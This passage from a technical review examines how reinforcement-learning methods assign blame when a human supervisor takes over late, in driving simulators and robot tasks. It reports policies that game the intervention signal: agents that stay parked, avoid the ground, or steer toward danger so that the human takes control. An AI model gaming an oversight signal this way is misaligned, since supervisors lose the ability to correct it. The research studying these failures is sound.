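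If the gating agent asked for help at step 106, the −1 would fall on step 105, and the steering error would receive $-0.99^{5}=-0.951$. The policy would not have started braking, so the log would contain no correct braking to penalize. If the gating agent waited until step 120, the result would be the same as with a late supervisor. AGSA collects no report when the gating agent fails to ask for help, so it is hard to directly correct an agent that regularly asks too late.

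Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the learning agent's errors may come long before the handover. They rely on reinforcement learning's "implicit credit assignment" to handle those errors, and argue that the task is easier than usual because interventions are more frequent than most sparse rewards. That argument weakens as the policy improves and interventions become rare.

They also prove that the combined system performs at least as well as the better of the human and the learning agent, minus $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the learned reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the subtracted term is 20,000 times the error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so an error of 0.005 makes the guarantee trivial.

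### Labelling the values themselves

Instead of assigning a reward to an intervention, a designer can set the value directly. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, do this on every step that the human controls. Their method, PVP, records both the human's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken. It trains the value of the first toward +1 and the value of the second toward −1, using the loss

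$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

For all other steps, it applies the usual update with no reward, $Q(s,a)\leftarrow\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which spreads the labelled values to the rest of the log.

They first tried a more obvious design, which gave a reward of +1 to human steps and −1 to the agent's rejected actions. The −1 reward was unusable because the car never carried out the rejected action, so the next state is unknown. With only the +1 reward, the agent learned to behave badly so that the human would always take control. Labels avoid the first problem because they need no next state, and they keep the values within a fixed range.

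In the MetaDrive driving simulator, people supervised each method using a keyboard. The table gives the number of steps the human drove and the share of test drives the finished policy completed.

| Method | Human steps | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 85.7% |
| PVP with the simulator's reward added | 12,800 | 75.5% |
| PVP without the spreading of values | 13,500 | 22.0% |
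| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 46.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 4.5% |

Spreading the values to other steps was therefore essential. Peng and colleagues report results for the best saved version of each policy and repeated the experiments with human supervisors fewer times than those without, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

PVP assumes an attentive human and does not model human delay. The update rule suggests what would go wrong in the kerb case. At step 120, the supervisor's steering gets the label +1, and the braking the policy would have continued gets −1. The update for step 119 uses the highest value available at step 120, which is the supervisor's +1, so the −1 does not reach earlier steps. Step 119 gets a value of 0.99, and the steering error, 20 steps before the takeover, can get $0.99^{20}=0.82$.

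Going straight in mid-lane can keep a higher value than other actions if the supervisor also drove straight there and received +1 for it. But if the policy would have gone straight too, the same action gets both +1 and −1, which cancel out. A supervisor who steps in late and hands back control quickly also provides few labels for ordinary driving. Still, PVP can succeed with little human driving. It learned to drive in MetaDrive with the human driving 37 per cent of the steps, in CARLA with about 28 per cent, and in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with about 6 per cent.

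In one of their ablations, the policy's success rate in the CARLA simulator fell from 73 to 20 per cent when they added random variation to its actions. The supervisors found it hard to respond when the car suddenly drove toward the side of the road. Exploration helps a value function compare alternatives, but here it also made the supervision worse.

### Learning from how the task ended

The methods so far treat the intervention as the signal. A critic, which is a value function that a learner uses to judge its policy, can also learn from whether the task succeeded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe such a method, RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence developed for its vision-language-action model. It has three stages, which the researchers can repeat:

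1. The robot attempts the task, and a person records whether it succeeded. In some attempts, an operator steps in to correct it.
2. The critic learns to predict the number of steps left until success. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra cost.
3. The critic estimates the advantage of each action. The policy trains on all the data, but each example includes a short text that marks the advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works alone, it receives the text for "positive".

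RECAP's critic fits the full observed outcome (Monte Carlo estimation) instead of bootstrapping, and it uses no discount, so the signal does not weaken for earlier actions. Amin and colleagues found this simple and highly reliable, though in principle less optimal than off-policy learning. They assume that each observation contains all the relevant information, but note that this is not generally true in robotics.

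The advantage of an action depends on what happens over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1}r_i+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Suppose that, in the kerb case, the drive needs 500 more steps from step 100 and that the takeover adds 30. The critic cannot detect the drift until it is visible at step 106, when its estimate falls by 30. With $N=10$, the advantage is −30 for steps 96 to 105 and zero elsewhere. The steering error receives blame along with nine innocent steps, but the braking does not, because the critic's estimate had already fallen by then. With $N=5$, only steps 101 to 105 receive blame, and the error escapes. The lookahead must be at least as long as the time an error takes to become visible.

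The fall in value can also be too small. Because the supervisor saved the drive, the steering error lost 30 steps instead of causing a failure. After a quick recovery, the value might fall so little that the error could pass the threshold for a positive advantage. The critic learns how serious a drift is mainly from attempts in which nobody stepped in and the task failed. Such failures are acceptable when a robot folds shirts in a laboratory, but not in a road test.

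RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever the critic estimates. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) keeps this rule in its version of RECAP for humanoid shop robots. The rule is reasonable if people always correct well. But Amin and colleagues, who developed RECAP, caution that taking over is disruptive and that even experts' interventions vary in quality, so they use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. *ROVE* drops the rule and uses its critic to evaluate the human's actions too.

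RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded laundry in a home they had not seen. They learned from demonstrations, unsupervised attempts and corrections together, so these results do not show how much the corrections contributed or how well the critic handled late corrections.

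### Leaving the steps before a takeover unjudged

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents HABC, a method that addresses rescued mistakes by dividing each episode according to who was in control. If a human takes over during an episode, only the policy's actions after the last takeover count as a success or failure. If the whole episode counted, a successful rescue would reward the mistakes that made it necessary, and a failed one would penalize the human's attempt.

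HABC has two critics. One estimates $p$, the probability that the task will succeed from the current state. The other estimates the number of steps left and learns only from successful runs. Let $A_v$ be the change in the first estimate over one step, measured on the log-odds scale, and let $A_e$ be the progress by the second estimate, less the one step used. A step from a successful run of the policy then counts in training with the weight

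$$g=1+\tanh\big((1-p)A_v+p\,A_e\big)$$

which lies between 0 and 2. Steps from failed runs get no weight. Human corrections initially get a weight of 1, and in a later phase the critics can weight them too.

The formula favours safety when success is doubtful and speed when it is likely. This weakens the safety penalty for mistakes that begin in a safe state. Suppose an action lowers the chance of success from 95 to 50 per cent and the robot later recovers by itself. $A_v$ is about −2.9, but its multiplier is only 0.05. If the second critic predicts no delay, the weight is 0.85, so the policy copies the mistake almost at full strength. If it predicts a delay of ten steps, the weight falls to nearly zero. The steering error in the kerb case would also begin in a safe state, so HABC would depend on the second critic to catch it.

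Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot, with 50 trials for each figure:

| Task | Demonstrations only | HABC, first round | Best saved version after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a pouch and zip it | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Open a paper bag and insert a bottle | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Pack three items and pull a drawstring | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The first-round figures are the fairer comparison because all the methods had had the same amount of practice by then. HABC did best on all three tasks. A simplified relative of RECAP, which used a single critic and labelled whole episodes, did worse. But it also filtered its data differently, so the difference in results doesn't show how much the division at the takeover contributed.

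In the kerb case, HABC would give the steps before step 120 neither credit nor blame for how the drive ended. The braking would then avoid blame and the steering error would get no credit for the rescue, but HABC would also discard the evidence that the supervisor had to step in. Since supervisors prevent most of the failures that would follow a drift, the first critic would have few examples of drifts that end badly, and it could rate the middle of a drift as safe until someone let the car hit the kerb.

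## What agents learn when the wrong action is blamed

Misplaced blame produces several kinds of failure. Researchers have seen a simulated car that would not leave its starting point, another that drove straight for the edge of the road, and a lunar lander that stayed away from the ground. Most of the observed failures come from experiments that did not vary the supervisor's delay, so a late takeover is only one possible cause. Two experiments did vary the delay and measured how much worse the policy became. Other failures, such as the car that stops braking when it drifts, have only been inferred from argument and arithmetic.

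### Punishing the agent's own recovery

In the kerb case, a penalty just before the takeover discourages correct braking. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, raise the same concern about their method, HACO. A person supervises a simulated car with their hands on a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over. HACO assigns the agent a cost at the first step of each takeover. The simplest choice would be a fixed cost of 1, but this can penalize an action that was already getting the car out of danger.

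Li and colleagues therefore scale the cost by how much the agent's intended action $a_n$ differs from the human's action $a_h$:

$$C=1-\frac{a_n^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two pairs, so the cost ranges from 0 for actions in the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. Suppose the policy would have kept braking at step 120 with the wheel straight.

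| Supervisor's first action | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|
| Brakes with the wheel straight | 0 |
| Brakes and steers away in equal measure | 0.29 |
| Only steers away | 1 |

The formula avoids penalizing the agent's braking only if the supervisor brakes too. In that case the value function has no cost to propagate back, so the steering error at step 100 isn't penalized either.

A reward for distance can discourage braking more directly. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a small electric car to follow a 250-metre road using images from one camera. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the car learned to drive as far as possible between takeovers. The best version trained for 11 episodes, about 15 minutes, and then drove the road without a takeover. A car that only drove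 straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

The safety driver stepped in once the car had left its lane and could no longer recover, so the signal always came late. The table applies this reward to the kerb case, with the discount factor of 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used. One step at full speed gives a reward of 1, and each step of braking cuts the speed by 5 per cent of its original value.

| Step | Logged action | Discounted reward | Alternative | Discounted reward |
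|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Steer toward the kerb | 8.7 | Go straight | 10 |
| 115 | Brake | 3.5 | Coast | 4.1 |

The learner would discover the steering error, but it would also learn to coast toward the kerb. The takeover comes at step 120 whether the car brakes or coasts, and a coasting car travels further before then. RLIF's penalty gives braking and coasting the same value, whereas a reward for speed favours coasting unless braking delays the takeover by at least two steps. Kendall and colleagues report no such behaviour, but their car only had to follow a lane at no more than 10 kilometres an hour.

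They did exclude some takeovers from the car's learning. When another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver could undo the episode, which restored the model to its earlier state. They also found in simulation that "conservative termination leads to a better policy", though they give no figures for this. Conservative termination presumably means ending the episode soon after the car begins to stray, which would put the signal closer to the fault.

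### Standing still and driving slowly

In the MetaDrive driving simulator, Li and colleagues tested versions of HACO with parts of its design changed. The test return in this table measures progress, speed and arrival.

| Version | Test return | Drives completed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 349 | 83% | Drives to the destination |
| Fixed cost of 1 for each takeover | 23 | 0 | Stays at the starting point |
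| No cost for takeovers | 85 | 0 | Drives straight toward the edge of the road |
| Supervisor takes over less often, for longer | 220 | 40% | Not described |

With the fixed cost, the agent did not move in the tests. Li and colleagues suggest that the person may have intervened at the wrong moments, so the agent could not learn to drive correctly. Their result does not establish this, because a stationary car avoids the takeover cost however promptly the supervisor reacts. The agent could have learned to stay put even if every intervention was perfectly timed. They also ran this version only once, with one person supervising. Kendall and colleagues' reward rules out this failure because a stationary car earns no reward.

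Removing the cost had the opposite effect. HACO gives high values to the human's actions, and bootstrapping carries those values back to whatever the agent did before the takeover. Driving toward the edge of the road therefore acquired a high value, because it led the human to take over. In tests without a supervisor, the agent drove off the road.

Even the full version of HACO drove cautiously. Li and colleagues describe their agents as slower than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and quick to give way at junctions. They attribute this to the supervisors, who usually slowed the car down to rescue it. An agent trained on the simulator's own reward completed about as many drives as HACO (82 per cent) but had a higher return (387). The human expert's return was 358, and HACO's was close to that. Late takeovers might make the agents even more cautious, since a car that is closer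 to trouble needs harder braking, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Avoiding the place where takeovers happen

A policy can also avoid takeovers by staying away from situations where they occur. Kendall and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for distance between takeovers may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across oncoming traffic in Britain. They suggest making the reward depend on the navigation command, so that a car told to turn right would gain nothing by going straight. They didn't observe the problem, because their car only had to follow a lane.

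In a simulated lunar lander studied by Pronovost and colleagues, a program triggered an emergency stop whenever the craft descended too quickly near the ground. Policies trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while those trained with RIFT, which also keeps the new policy close to an existing one, learned to land. The program reacted immediately, so the RLIF policies learned to avoid the ground even without a delayed signal.

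The choice of rule affected what the policies failed to learn. When the program checked only the craft's horizontal motion or position, some of RIFT's policies crashed because the rule did not penalize crashes. RLIF's policies also varied considerably between training runs, even under the same rule.

In another simulated task, a two-legged robot had to run. RLIF's policy bounced up and down while it crept forward, and RIFT's policy ran faster. An agent can therefore also avoid interventions by moving slowly, without doing the task well.

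### Why avoiding takeovers does not define the task

Pronovost and colleagues explain these results by describing each policy by how it divides its time. For a policy $\pi$, they define

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr[s_t=s,\;a_t=a]$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of time the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting less. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes there, the policy's intervention rate is the weighted sum $\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$.

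The shares that policies can achieve form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. A weighted sum of these shares is lowest at a corner of the polytope or along a whole edge or side. All policies whose shares lie there avoid interventions equally well.

The size of the face, the set of policies that avoid interventions, depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best policy, the face is a single point, and avoiding interventions means doing the task perfectly. If the supervisor reacts only to cars near a kerb, the face is large. It includes driving to the destination, staying parked and circling the block forever. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. If the difference is small, any policy that avoids interventions earns nearly as much true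 reward as the best of them.

RLIF has no information for choosing among these policies. It adds a small bonus for random behaviour, and Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the bonus shrinks to zero, RLIF selects the most random policy that avoids interventions. They also prove that no method of choosing suits every task, because whichever of these policies a method selects, another of them does better under some reward.

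RIFT makes its choice using a prior policy $\pi_0$, which an engineer might obtain by behaviour cloning. It trains the new policy $\pi$ to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in a state, and $\omega$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the prior. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy under this objective never has a higher intervention rate than the prior.

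In practice, Pronovost and colleagues treat the prior as a narrow bell curve around its usual action. With their standard $\omega$ of 0.001, the penalty for departing from that action is 0.2 times the squared distance from it, where each control runs from −1 to 1. In the kerb case, braking and coasting at step 115 have equal values under RLIF, so its policy would choose between them more or less at random. Under RIFT, coasting instead of braking fully adds a penalty of 0.2 at each step, so its policy favours braking. Changing the steering at step 100 by 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.002 and avoids most of the takeover penalty.

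The benefit depends on what the prior contains. Pronovost and colleagues built a prior by training a policy from scratch on the intervention penalty alone. That prior succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate, because the prior contained no information beyond the interventions. A real prior could also contain the fault. If the kerb policy had learned to steer toward kerbs by copying parked cars, staying close to it would preserve the habit wherever the penalty did not apply.

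### How delay changed the results

Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the emergency stop by a fixed number of steps after the program's criterion was met. They do not say which task these figures come from, but it is probably the lunar lander. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Delay in steps | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 |
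| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |

Even without any delay, RLIF failed in more than a third of its attempts. With delays of 4 to 20 steps, success was lower than with prompt stops, but the ranges in the table overlap too much to show a clear trend as the delay grows. Success collapsed between 20 and 32 steps.

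Discounting does not explain a collapse of that size. With the factor of 0.99 that Pronovost and colleagues used for the lander, 72 per cent of a penalty remains after 32 steps. Another possible cause is the test procedure. If the episode ends before the delayed stop arrives, the stop falls on the last step. With a long delay, that step will often be the touchdown, so the policy may be penalised for reaching the ground, whatever the craft did wrong earlier. This would strengthen the policy's incentive to stay in the air. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the decline to credit assignment in general and do not examine what the RLIF policies did at each delay.

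RIFT could have succeeded steadily without finding the action at fault. It places the same −1 at the same late step and relies on the same kind of value function, but its prior already contains much of the knowledge needed for the task. The table does not include the prior's own success rate, so it is unclear how much RIFT learned from the late stops.

The supervisor was also easier to learn from than a person, because it was a program that judged each action using an optimal policy's value function, and its delay stayed constant within each test. Pronovost and colleagues ran no experiments with human supervisors.

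In a separate test, the program sometimes stopped the agent for no reason, as a nervous supervisor might. When 80 per cent of good runs would have included a false stop, RIFT succeeded 92 per cent of the time and RLIF 47 per cent. At 99 per cent, RIFT succeeded 61 per cent of the time and RLIF 59 per cent. A false stop misplaces a penalty and also ends the run, so the agent never sees the later steps. Missed interventions did less harm to RIFT, which still succeeded 95 per cent of the time when the program ignored 99 per cent of the steps that called for a stop.

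### Learning the rescue but not the prevention

Zhu and colleagues used a humanoid experiment to measure how much late corrections worsen HG-DAgger's performance when the amount of expert data stays the same. The supervisor was a program, because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control. The program followed the accumulated-error rule, where the error at each step was the squared difference between the policy's action and its own. The results include the average rewards, their spread and a second measure.

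| Average delay of the takeovers | Average reward | "Termination" figure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 ± 194 | 2.14 ± 0.72 |
| Average | 3,714 ± 310 | 4.33 ± 1.79 |
| High | 3,343 ± 323 | 6.69 ± 1.89 |

The ranges are one standard deviation. From low to high delay, the reward fell by 20 per cent and the termination figure roughly tripled. The reward differed between average and high delay by only a little more than one standard deviation, so the comparison between low and high delay is more reliable.

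Zhu and colleagues do not state the unit of the humanoid termination figures. In their driving tests, the column with the same heading gives the fraction of drives that ended early, but the humanoid figures cannot be fractions because they reach 15.10 for EIL. They could be percentages of runs or counts of some kind, so only the ratios between them have a clear meaning.

The experiment shows that the same amount of expert data teaches less when the expert steps in late, but not what the humanoid learned instead. Jiang and colleagues' physical robots provide stronger evidence that agents can learn to recover from mistakes without learning to prevent them. These robots made unnecessary recovery movements about ten times as often after training on corrections without a preview. The weaving small car in HG-DAgger fits the same explanation.

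A shorter delay helped the humanoid, whereas the drawer-opening robot learned more when its expert waited. These results are compatible because the drawer expert could take over before anything had gone wrong, while the humanoid's supervisor acted only after errors had accumulated. A shorter delay therefore brought the humanoid's data closer to the errors.

According to *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, relabelling the steps that precede a human takeover teaches a robot to prevent mistakes as well as correct them.

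### Rewarding the action at fault

A learner can also treat the early mistake as a good action, as EIL does in the kerb case when its window is short. Zhu and colleagues say EIL failed on the simulated highway for the same reason.

EIL did not fail on every task. On Zhu and colleagues' simulated roundabout, it completed 61 per cent of its drives, the same as HG-DAgger, and had fewer terminations (30 per cent against 36). At the intersection it completed 48 per cent, compared with HG-DAgger's 52. Treating early faults as acceptable may therefore do little damage on some tasks, though on the humanoid EIL had the lowest reward of the five methods, at 2,433. Zhu and colleagues inferred the cause of EIL's failures from how the policies drove, without checking which actions the learned cost rated acceptable.

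When a human takes over and the task succeeds, bootstrapping can carry the value of that success back across the takeover and raise the estimated value of the agent's earlier faulty actions. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that this happens in HIL-SERL (*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026). The policy then repeats the faulty movements because it is trained to choose actions with high estimated value.

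Their method, PACT, tries to remove the undeserved credit in three steps:

1. A small network learns to estimate progress from 20 successful demonstrations, in which the target rises evenly from 0 to 1.
2. When a human rescues the robot, PACT finds the first earlier step after which the estimate soon falls by more than a set margin. It marks a faulty segment from there until progress resumes, or until the takeover.
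3. PACT compares the values of the human's action and the policy's action at the takeover. If the value function prefers the policy's action, PACT subtracts the difference, multiplied by a weight, from the learning target of every step in the segment.

The weight grows toward the end of the segment because Liu and colleagues consider later actions more reliable evidence of what caused the takeover. In the kerb case, this is backwards. If PACT marks steps 100 to 119 and the weight grows from $e^{-2}$ to 1, the steering error gets a weight of 0.14 and the first braking step gets 0.66.

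Bootstrapping partly offsets this. Each lowered target also lowers the target of the step before it, so the steering error accumulates reductions from the whole segment. But braking still loses value directly, while coasting loses none because it is not in the log. PACT could therefore remove the credit from the steering error and still teach the car not to brake.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, PACT achieved an average success rate of 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and reduced the human's share of the steps from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent. On the hardest task, an assembly, success rose from 10.0 to 62.5 per cent. The marked segments also matched visible failures such as hesitation and wrong grasps. However, PACT also trains the policy directly to imitate the human's corrections and move away from its own rejected actions, so the comparison with HIL-SERL doesn't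 show how much of the gain came from better credit assignment.

A bonus for human actions can cause the same error on purpose-built data. Q-OIL, a learning method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, adds a reward $b$ to every human-controlled step to encourage the robot to explore in the direction of the corrections. In an ordinary value function, bootstrapping would carry the bonus back and reinforce the actions that led to the takeover. If the supervisor in the kerb case drove for 20 steps and the policy had learned to copy the supervisor's driving, the value estimate for the steering error would rise by up to 15 times the bonus at a discount factor of 0.99.

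Q-OIL avoids this with two value functions. One, $Q_{\mathrm{TD}}$, learns only from the task's reward. The other, which guides the policy, trains toward

$$r^{\text{task}}+r^{\text{bonus}}+\gamma\,Q_{\mathrm{TD}}(s',a')$$

The bonus therefore raises the value of a human step but not the value of the step before it. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that this separation was critical for stable training. It also lets the bonus fade as the robot improves, because human steps make up less of the data. But $Q_{\mathrm{TD}}$ still learns from tasks that succeeded only after a rescue, so the steering error can keep the undeserved credit that PACT was designed to remove.
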